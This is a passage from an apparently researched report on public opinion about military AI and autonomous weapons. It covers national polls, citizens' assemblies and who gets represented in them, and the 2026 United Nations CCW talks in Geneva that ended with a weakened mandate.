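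Both had studied only Americans, as did many later experiments. These often made the target a terrorist group, which may have raised approval. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China to test whether the results held elsewhere. They varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what respondents learned about targeting risks, such as a weapon misidentifying its targets.

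According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected respondents similarly in all four countries. The identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries, which fits the high Chinese ratings in the nine-country survey.

The result on risk matters for the talks in Geneva because it suggests that concern about targeting mistakes is not unique to Western democracies. The result on enemies is limited, because terrorists and aggressors are both unsympathetic and no respondents were asked to imagine the weapon flying over their own town.

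Public support for AI weapons can depend heavily on whether rivals develop them first. In 2025 Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded after his AI commission closed. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 percent supported and 48 percent opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* gives the sample as 3,128 adults and reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent.

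*Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 American survey with the same pattern, in which support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 percent to 45 percent if adversaries were developing similar weapons. The increase was 15 points in 2018 and 14 in 2025, although overall support was higher in 2025. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel studied the same question with 2,500 Americans, and Jungherr and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that competition with an adversary raises support.

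The people who changed their answer may still have real convictions, because someone can consistently prefer that nobody builds a weapon but want their own country to have it if others do. Supporters of a treaty and supporters of an arms build-up could both claim many of these people. Neither of Gallup's two questions includes the option of a ban that would also bind rivals, so neither side can tell from the answers how many it would win.

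Differences by age give a better reason to doubt that opinion is stable. In an earlier Ipsos survey, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, 41 percent of Americans under 35 supported using the weapons, compared with 28 percent of those aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's 2025 survey, older adults were more supportive than younger ones. Differences in wording might explain some of this reversal, but it is a large change if people's moral views on the subject are supposed to be settled.

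### American polls on the Pentagon and Anthropic

After the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over permitted uses of Anthropic's AI, pollsters asked about the dispute in three surveys within about two weeks.

Morning Consult carried out the first poll on 25 February 2026, questioning 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Two-thirds said that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how their products are used, even if the government disagrees. When asked to choose, 53 percent backed the companies' right to set restrictions and 29 percent backed requiring them to give the military full access.

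In the same poll, *Flash Survey* (2026), Morning Consult asked "How concerned are you, if at all," about six alarming uses of AI, from misinformation to weapons that fire without human involvement. Between 53 and 56 percent of respondents were "very concerned" about each one. Because the results were so similar, people may have been expressing a general unease about AI instead of weighing each use.

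Only 12 percent of respondents had heard "a lot" about the dispute itself, and 56 percent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Among those aware of it, half called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35 percent called it necessary for national security.

The second poll had a sponsor with a clearer stake, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The group had Morning Consult question 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment rather than being left entirely to AI systems". These two options leave out decision-support systems such as Maven, which keep a human in place but may leave little time for judgment, so the Pentagon could agree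 with the statement without changing Maven.

*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters, conducted by the polling company Change Research from 8 to 12 March. The first of the two questions it describes named neither side and asked what should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Forty-two percent said the company should decide, 23 percent wanted a compromise, and 17 percent said the military should be able to use any important American technology.

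The second question described Anthropic's rules as limits to prevent misuse, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defence without conditions. Anthropic then led by 47 percent to 31. The government's side gained 14 points, perhaps because the question no longer offered a compromise and voters now knew which politician was involved. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78 percent to 4, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14. In the ITIF poll, which asked about human control without naming a politician, 81 percent of both parties had wanted a human to make the final decision.

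Taken together, the American polls from 2025 and 2026 can supply a number for almost any position on autonomous weapons:

- 21 percent support developing and deploying them (ITIF).
- 39 percent support developing them (Gallup).
- 53 percent support developing them if other countries do so first (Gallup).
- 71 percent agree that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it chooses not to deploy them (ITIF).

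These figures are compatible because each comes from a different question. But someone who sees only one of them in a speech or diplomatic statement can't tell how much it depends on the wording. The most consistent result across the polls is that people want a human involved in decisions to kill, though opinion is much less settled on what that human has to do.

### Polled countries and countries at war

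*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States about their responses to stories about weaponised AI. The national polls and experiments discussed here, including this survey and the two Ipsos surveys from the last decade, covered 29 countries, counting Taiwan as one.

For comparison, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 armed conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state and killed at least 25 people in battle that year. This was the highest number since its records began in 1946. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) places these conflicts in 35 countries.

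| Survey | Countries covered | Of these, countries with a state-based conflict at home in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and colleagues | China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, United Kingdom, United States | None |
| Rosendorf and colleagues | Brazil, China, Germany, United States | None |
| Bode and colleagues | France, India, Japan, United States | India |
| Gallup and the three 2026 polls | United States | None |
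| Ipsos, 2018 | Europe: Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom. Americas: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, United States. Elsewhere: Australia, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey | Colombia, India, Israel, Russia, possibly Turkey |

The earlier Ipsos survey adds only Saudi Arabia. India, Israel and Russia fought other states in 2025. Colombia counts because its army was still fighting guerrilla groups. Turkey is an uncertain case because its main armed opponent, the Kurdish PKK, announced in May 2025 that it would disband. The overlap is therefore four or five countries out of 35, or only India if the old Ipsos surveys are excluded.

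The result depends somewhat on what counts as a conflict. If fighting between gangs and other non-state groups counted, the overlap would also include Brazil and Mexico, which Rustad names with Colombia as the main sites of such fighting in the Americas. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* uses a broader definition and finds armed conflict in 49 states. It also reports that AI-assisted targeting and autonomous weapons are now routinely used in armed conflicts.

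Some of the countries with the worst violence are missing from these surveys. Uppsala University attributes at least 94,700 deaths in 2025 to the war between Russia and Ukraine, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths worldwide. Ipsos questioned Russians in 2018, but none of the surveys included Ukrainians. They also omit Sudan, Myanmar, Iran, Syria, Yemen and Mali, although other researchers do run surveys inside war zones. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their own work left out active conflict zones and several countries central to military AI, including Israel, India and Russia.

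A country's inclusion in a poll also doesn't mean that pollsters heard from the people nearest the fighting. In 2018, Ipsos questioned 500 people in Israel, in a sample not designed to represent Gaza, and 576 in India, too few to give separate results for Kashmir. The survey took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the present war in Gaza, so most of the Russians and Israelis in the sample had not yet seen the kind of war they were asked about.

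## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are two kinds of mini-public. Organisers use a lottery to choose a group that resembles a population, and its members learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views. In an ordinary poll, pollsters get only a few minutes of each person's time, so many people who rate military AI on a seven-point scale have never had anyone explain a targeting system to them. According to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, organisers have held more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums around the world.

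### How the two methods work

Both methods begin with a random draw of names or addresses. Most people invited decline, and those who accept tend to be better educated than average. The organisers therefore pick from the volunteers to fill quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education and region.

In a deliberative poll, participants first answer a questionnaire. They then receive briefing material with the main arguments for and against each proposal and discuss it in small groups. A moderator makes sure everyone can speak but takes no side. Participants put questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another, then answer the same questionnaire again. They don't have to agree on anything, because the poll measures how their answers change. Researchers often give both questionnaires to a control group that does not deliberate, to separate the effect of the discussion from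 that of news during the same period.

A citizens' assembly has similar briefings, experts and moderated groups but usually lasts longer, often several weekends. Its members draft recommendations and vote on them, so they can propose something the organisers hadn't thought of, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can only answer questions that someone else wrote. However, an assembly's recommendations are harder to compare with those of an assembly in another country, or with what its own members thought on the first day.

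### Germany's assembly and autonomous weapons

No prominent mini-public seems to have been devoted entirely to military AI. But in early 2021, a German citizens' assembly on the country's role in the world discussed AI in weapons and took a position on it.

The president and Council of Elders of the Bundestag, the German parliament, proposed the assembly's theme. Mehr Demokratie, an association that campaigns for direct democracy, initiated the assembly, and foundations and other private donors paid for it. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Germany's Role in the World* (2021), the organisers drew 84 municipalities by lot and asked each for random names from its population register. They sent 4,352 invitations and started with 169 members, about one for every 26 invitations. The members met online for 50 hours, and 152 stayed to the end. The process cost €1.85 million, about €12,000 for each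 person who finished.

The quotas worked well for sex and region but less well for education. People whose highest qualification was from a Hauptschule, the most basic type of secondary school, made up 30 percent of the population but 10 percent of the assembly, although the organisers had telephoned and visited people to reduce this gap. Only German citizens aged 16 or over could take part, which excluded refugees without German citizenship, including any who had fled the wars that the assembly discussed.

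The organisers randomly divided the members into five groups of about 30. One group, on peace and security, discussed military equipment and AI in modern weapons, among other topics. Its experts included a retired four-star general, the coordinator of an initiative for non-violent security policy, and Ulrike Franke, who studies drones and AI in warfare. The group concluded that weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention are to be abandoned", and that Germany should urge its allies to do the same. Mehr Demokratie points out that the group objected only to fully autonomous weapons and so indirectly accepted remote-controlled drones.

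The full assembly passed the recommendation containing this demand by 137 votes to 9, but the same vote covered several other issues. The recommendation's headline called for a modern and efficient army, and its text also covered meeting NATO's target of spending 2 percent of national income on defence, controlling arms exports and giving soldiers better psychological support. A member who cared mainly about equipment and one who cared mainly about autonomous weapons could both have voted yes. The groups also tended to put forward only proposals that looked likely to win a majority, so nearly every vote was lopsided.

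Almost 70 percent of participants said in the official evaluation that they had changed their views on individual issues, especially export policy and China. Bürgerrat's *Good marks for Citizens' Assembly*, which summarises the evaluation, gives no comparable figure for autonomous weapons.

The assembly also reached its conclusions a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and voted by 117 to 25 for a relationship with Russia based on partnership. A new German assembly might still reject autonomous weapons, but the 2021 vote is poor evidence that it would.

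### Other mini-publics on AI and security

Other mini-publics have dealt with security uses of AI or AI in general. The table also includes two smaller exercises that used some of the same methods.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Were military uses on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European citizen summits, 2014 | 2,000 in nine countries | Surveillance technology used for security | No, but security uses were the main subject |
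| Manchester citizens' jury, 2019 | One local jury | AI decisions in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare | No |
| German assembly, 2021 | 169 | Foreign policy | Yes, as part of one group's programme |
| Meta's forum on generative AI | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots should behave | No |
| Liverpool and Cambridge dialogue, 2024 | 40 | AI in public services, including policing | No |
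| British citizens' panel, published 2025 | 33 | Data processing by national security agencies | No, but intelligence work was the main subject |

The British panel came closest to discussing software that sorts intelligence. *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) combined the panel with a representative survey of more than 3,000 adults and found strong overall support for such processing. But Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* noted that the public knew little about what security agencies do. That is a reason to brief people before asking their views, and to look closely at who briefs them.

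DATA-PSST's *Public Feeling on Privacy Security Surveillance* (2015) describes the 2014 summits, where citizens in countries from Norway to Hungary discussed surveillance technologies. A later paper, *Developing the Citizen Summit Method*, takes up a long-running criticism that researchers in this field often ask how much privacy people would give up for security, as if more of one always meant less of the other. Participants who spend a day discussing that question may therefore be carefully weighing a false choice.

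Data Justice Lab (2022) lists the Manchester jury among several British mini-publics on data and AI. The 2024 dialogue, organised by ai@cam, consisted of two workshops where members of the public talked with AI specialists in groups of seven or eight. *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2025), a smaller British study, used four focus groups. These can show how people reason but are not meant to represent a population or make recommendations.

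Deliberative polls give the best evidence of how learning about AI changes opinion. Stanford CDDRL, a university centre that studies democracy and development, describes two. In one, Meta and the centre's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together national samples from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants met by video in 166 small groups moderated by AI. They discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Afterwards, participants saw AI more positively, and the views of AI users and non-users had moved closer together.

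The other poll, by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, was about governments using AI to decide where refugees live, who enters a welfare-to-work programme and which prisoners get parole. It had a control group too, and participants became more supportive of this use of AI as they learned about the cases. These decisions affect people with little power over the outcome, which makes them a closer parallel to military targeting than chatbots are. But a random sample of the public contains few refugees or prisoners, so most participants were judging software that would be used on other people.

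Support for targeting software might well fall as people learn more about it. A briefing on parole software can compare it with the record of human parole boards, but a briefing on the targeting system Lavender would have to include the reported 20-second checks. None of these cases tested the effect of such a briefing on a mini-public.

### Who gets a seat in a world assembly

A national assembly excludes people in other countries by design. A global assembly could include them, but if it drew its members strictly by population, it would still have no members from most of the places where armies use AI systems.

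Suppose an assembly has 100 seats and fills each by a random draw from the world's population. A group that makes up a share *p* of that population would get 100*p* seats on average. The chance that any one seat goes to someone outside the group is 1 − *p*, so the chance that the group gets no seats is (1 − *p*)^100.

Sudan has about 50 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, so *p* is about 0.0061. It would average 0.61 of a seat per assembly and has a 54 percent chance of getting none. Gaza has about 2.1 million people, so *p* is about 0.00026. It would average 0.026 of a seat, or about one member in every 40 assemblies, and has a 97 percent chance of getting none in a given assembly. The United States, with roughly 340 million people, would average four members per assembly.

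A larger assembly helps Sudan much sooner than it helps Gaza.

| Seats | Expected from Sudan | Chance of none | Expected from Gaza | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 54% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 500 | 3.0 | 5% | 0.13 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | 0.26 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 61 | Almost zero | 2.6 | 8% |

An assembly would need about 11,700 members to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one person from Gaza. It would cost over €140 million at the German cost per head, though a large online event might be cheaper per person.

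Regional quotas don't solve the problem either. Africa has a little under a fifth of the world's people, so it would get about 19 of the 100 seats. If organisers filled those 19 at random from within Africa, Sudan would still have about a 54 percent chance of getting none.

The simplest remedy is to reserve seats. Reserving one seat each for Sudan and Gaza would leave 98 for everyone else, who would lose less than 2 percent of their expected representation. Gaza's seat would account for most of the unequal treatment. An ordinary seat represents 82 million people, so a person in Gaza would have 39 times the usual weight, compared with 1.6 times for a person in Sudan. If the organisers reserved 20 seats for people in war zones and drew only the other 80 by population, every country's expected number of ordinary seats would fall by a fifth, from about 4.1 to 3.3 for the United States.

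One seat may also be too few to matter. Most of the discussion in an assembly takes place in small groups. If 100 members split into groups of ten, nine groups would have no one from Sudan. Putting a Sudanese member in every group would take ten seats, 16 times the country's share.

A deliberative poll could include more people from Sudan than their share of the population and still report a proportional result. In a poll of 100 people, organisers would invite ten from Sudan, let them take part fully, and then weight the final questionnaires so that the ten together counted as 0.61 of a person. This would reduce precision only modestly, since the weighted answers would be about as reliable as those of 91 people chosen without oversampling. But each Sudanese answer would count for about one-eighteenth of anyone else's, which may be acceptable statistically but would be hard to defend to someone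 whose town is under attack. Weighting also works less well in an assembly, because members draft the text together and organisers cannot adjust how much each member's arguments influence it.

Whether an assembly's seats should be proportional to population depends on its purpose. If it is meant to estimate world opinion, a tiny share for Gaza is accurate. If it is meant to include the people whose lives a system may alter, population is the wrong measure, and reserving seats for them corrects the sample.

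### Plans for a global assembly on AI

In mid-2024 Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, held interviews and workshops on how a global assembly might work. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out five designs:

- Ordinary people review the results of AI summits and scientific reports.
- An independent global assembly meets on AI alone.
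- Organisers in many countries hold separate dialogues and combine the results.
- Large numbers of people contribute online, and software helps to find patterns in what they say.
- Deliberative processes on other subjects add questions about AI.

The separate dialogues soon became part of a larger plan. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the French participation company Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI. It planned to combine local dialogues with a global deliberative poll in 2025 and 2026, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*. The target was 10,000 people from over 100 countries. If organisers drew them from the whole world by population, they would probably include a few people from Gaza, on the arithmetic above. Switzerland, the United Kingdom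 and France joined the coalition. The Democracy Without Borders article and Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* both mention one event that had already taken place, a student assembly with nearly 70 participants.

Precedents on that scale suggest that a world assembly on AI is feasible. Missions Publiques had earlier involved more than 5,500 people in 77 countries in discussions on the future of the internet, and over 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in a Stanford deliberative poll on bullying in virtual worlds. By March 2026, a global assembly on climate and food security had also completed its international sessions. However, none of these projects required participants to discuss weapons with people who might be on the opposite side of a war.

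Connected by Data has since focused on linking public deliberation to official meetings. In March 2026 it worked with the Swiss foreign ministry and the Iswe Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, to hold an online workshop for more than 50 people. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) records that some participants objected to the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees. Others doubted that the United Nations would welcome criticism, citing reports that organisers had censored speeches at its AI for Good event.

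The result that July was *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies and three co-authors. It proposes a permanent "citizens' track" linked to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and to the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. Local assemblies would feed into global meetings through what the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* calls "docking points", places in the official process where someone has to consider the assemblies' findings. Davies and the co-authors launched the paper at a side event of the first Global Dialogue. Supporters also met at the UN in Geneva that month to plan the next steps towards the summit (Davies, 2026, *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*).

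Two years after the five designs, the independent global assembly on AI still seems to be a proposal. Military AI faces a further obstacle because the General Assembly limited the Global Dialogue to non-military uses when creating it in 2025. A citizens' track that fed only into the Dialogue could meet its own goals without ever discussing military systems such as Maven.

### Can the method handle military AI?

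Secrecy is a difficulty for assemblies. The government could give members security clearances, but vetting would remove people with foreign relatives, criminal records or radical politics, so the group would no longer resemble the population. An assembly would probably have to discuss only principles and published cases, and leave classified error rates to legislators with clearances.

The briefing may be a bigger problem, because whoever writes it can influence the result without saying anything false. In Horowitz's experiment, a few favourable facts were enough to raise support for autonomous weapons. In Germany, the organisers tried to share this power. Party groups, outside experts and randomly chosen citizens helped to set the agenda, and officials from several ministries, including defence, joined workshops on it. Three foreign-policy specialists then helped the organising institutes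 choose topics and speakers.

The peace and security group looked closely at Afghanistan and Mali without hearing from an expert who represented an Afghan or Malian organisation. One of its nine experts had lived in Mali for four years, but she was running a German aid project there. Other groups in the same assembly heard from a Cypriot peace activist and a professor at a South African university, so it was possible to invite speakers from abroad. An assembly on targeting software could have survivors of strikes and the officers who use the software check the same briefing. Organisers could also give each half of an assembly a briefing written by a different team, and compare the halves' conclusions before anyone cites the result.

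Taking part could also put people in danger. Mehr Demokratie published the names and home towns of the German members to thank them. Doing the same for someone in Sudan or Iran who had criticised an army could get that person arrested or killed. Organisers can keep names secret, but then outsiders can't check that the lottery was fair. They can recruit people who have fled abroad, but those people are no longer living under drones and may differ politically from those who stayed. The lottery is also harder to run in a war. Germany's depended on accurate local registers, which quickly go out of date when people are displaced.

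Another question is whether anyone acts on the results. The German members handed their report to the president of the Bundestag and representatives of all its party groups in March 2021. The Bundestag had described the assembly as a pilot project, and the organisers' plan for what came next listed only a "possible discussion" in parliament and a "possible referral" to committees. Most members didn't expect politicians to adopt everything, but 89 percent wanted a stronger political commitment to dealing with the results. The Lords committee on AI weapons, by contrast, received a formal reply.

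A government could promise in advance to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and explain any refusal. This would take little effort and would at least leave a public record. The promise would not bind the government to accept the recommendations, and many people would not want it to be bound, since voters cannot remove assembly members who get a military question wrong.

Some supporters answer several of these objections by giving assemblies a narrower job. They think an assembly should decide which values matter and how much risk is acceptable, and leave technical questions, such as why a model misidentified a vehicle, to specialists. Members might decide whether software may ever nominate a person for attack, or how much time an officer must have to reject a recommendation. They could also set limits for emergencies beforehand and later review whether officials had kept to them,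 but they would not have to decide within minutes how to respond to an attack.

It is sensible for an assembly to set limits and for engineers and officers to apply them, but the two tasks overlap. Suppose an assembly decides that no more than one target in 100 may be a civilian. Someone still has to decide who counts as a civilian and how to check after a building has collapsed. If engineers or officers make those choices, they can change what the limit means without changing the number. The assembly would therefore need to review its rules after seeing how others applied them, and that review is at least as important as the original decision.

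The narrower job also makes it more important who takes part. If 160 Germans decide what risk of error is acceptable in a German mission abroad, they are deciding for people who nearly all live somewhere else. The peace and security group recommended that Germany make its procedures for foreign missions transparent to the population of the country where its troops serve. In the terms used earlier, this would inform those people but leave the decision about acceptable risk to Germans.

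## Who may speak in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Only governments decide the outcome. Anyone else can take part only through a national delegation or an organisation that attends as an observer.

### Parties, observers and closed rooms

Most of the CCW's rules about weapons are in its five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers or the unexploded shells that wars leave behind. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia and the United States could therefore decline to join a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons, but they can also use the consensus rule to stop the other parties from adopting one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that 128 parties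 have that power.

Consensus does not require every party to support a text. The president of a meeting asks whether anyone objects, and silence counts as consent, so a party has to be in the room to use its veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". Many other international bodies settle such disputes by majority vote. (Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and writes a newsletter that follows the talks closely.)

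About a third of the UN's members have never joined the CCW, and several of them have wars on their territory. Sudan signed the treaty in 1981 but has not ratified it. Myanmar, Iran, Syria and Yemen are not parties either. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, yet Sudan's government cannot object to any rule the parties write. Ukraine, Israel and Palestine are all parties, so any of them can block a text. The Palestinian delegate, however, answers to the government in Ramallah, which has had little control over Gaza since 2007.

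As an observer, Sudan's government has roughly the same standing as the European Union, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots. Observers may submit papers, listen to open sessions and speak when the chair calls on them, usually after the parties.

The UN films the formal sessions and posts transcripts, so anyone can check what a delegation said. But much of the drafting happens in informal sessions without cameras. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the Group of Governmental Experts, which has drafted possible rules, held two evening consultations without civil society in one week of March 2026. Observers had a separate online consultation in January. There, the chair presented changes that his team had already made to the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations*.

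Closed sessions let a delegate try out a compromise without committing a government to it. But they also make it hard for outsiders to tell which state removed a sentence from a draft, so citizens cannot easily hold their own delegation to account for what it deleted.

### A majority of 42, 70, 100 or 163

In 2023 the parties told the expert group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Dutch chair then produced a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from that draft. The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined.

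At the same session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this wording was too weak to protect civilians.

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). American and Russian representatives had already removed a number of safeguards from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, which NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

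The CCW's review conference, which usually meets every five years, was due to make the next decision in November. A clear majority of states supported a treaty going into the conference, though the size of that majority depends on what they were supporting.

| Number of states | When | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | September 2025 | Negotiating on the basis of the expert group's draft |
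| Over 70 | March 2026 | The same |
| 130 | October 2026 | A new treaty on autonomous weapons, by campaigners' count |
| 163 | 29 October 2026 | A General Assembly committee's call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |
| About 100 | November 2026 | Legally binding rules, by press counts at the conference |

The figure of 163 is the largest partly because every UN member could vote, including those outside the CCW, and partly because an "instrument" can be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Five states voted against: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Nine abstained. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports the vote. It also mentions a poll in which 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The poll was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for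 such a treaty.

### Russia's terms for observers

The CCW had procedural problems well before November 2026. A year earlier, the parties cut their annual meeting from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, writes that states at past meetings had held up debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers or insisting on informal sessions. Finding someone willing to chair the review conference also seemed to be hard, though Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually took the role.

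On 12 and 13 November 2026, the states parties to two of the existing protocols, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, held their yearly reviews. Russia would accept the agendas only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also required the whole segment to stop if any party reported a breach. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

Russia's target was the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia called this an abuse of observer status. The complaint has some merit, since all 27 EU members are parties and can condemn the invasion themselves. But the remedy covered every observer, so if the EU had mentioned Ukraine, Russia could have silenced the ICRC as well. Giving observers a slot at the end of the day would also have limited their contribution, because they would have commented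 on a paragraph only after the states had finished discussing it.

Ireland, which held the EU presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation would take over powers that belong to the conference president. Britain said moving observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". Panama and the United States also objected, so the United States agreed with the majority about who could speak, although it opposed the majority's position on what the talks should produce.

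The review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda as well, Arete News reported that evening in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Without an agenda, the conference could not hold formal discussions, so the other states continued informally. According to Politico, as cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), the informal talks were a way around Russia's veto, and Russia kept out observers, including the EU.

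Observers thus had less access in the room where states drafted the mandate than Russia had offered them the week before. They still had some influence outside the room. Drafts leaked, and campaigners were criticising one to reporters by Friday afternoon. But lobbying in a corridor depends on knowing a friendly delegate and leaves no public record of what an observer asked for or how states answered.

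### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The most ambitious proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The plan set no prohibitions in advance. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Schialer and Thöni discussed it in private with diplomats based in Geneva from 28 October.

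Most parties that spoke early in the conference week backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted one within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs how the wording then changed.

| Time | What the draft told states to do |
|---|---|
| 14 October | Negotiate a protocol and submit a draft in 2027 |
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol and complete a draft by 2028 |
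| Thursday 19 November, evening | All key terms in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and new rules only "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
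| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening, almost all of the central sentences were in square brackets, which mark disputed words in a UN draft. The majority made the first big concession before 2:00 on Saturday, giving up "protocol" in the hope of keeping "negotiate". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" anyway, and also to "prohibitions and restrictions", which closely echoes the CCW's full title. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

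The loss of the word "protocol" matters more than the change of verb, which attracted the most attention, because a protocol is a treaty and an instrument may be no more than a list of good practices. The verb "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, and states adopted the convention five years later. The expert group is to report back in 2028, and any party can then refuse to make the result binding.

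Other countries besides Russia contributed to this outcome. On the first day, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Supporters of rules disagreed about what form they should take. France wanted a partly binding document and Germany wanted an "international instrument", although both had signed Brazil's statement the year before. A Brazilian diplomat said that treaty supporters such as Ireland, Austria and Brazil softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said on Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

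In a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward". There is some progress since 2023, because states are now to write an instrument rather than just elements of one. But within four days they lost the treaty, the prohibitions and the word "negotiate", which were all in the proposal most of them had supported on Tuesday. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result.

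### Which parties attend, and who speaks for them

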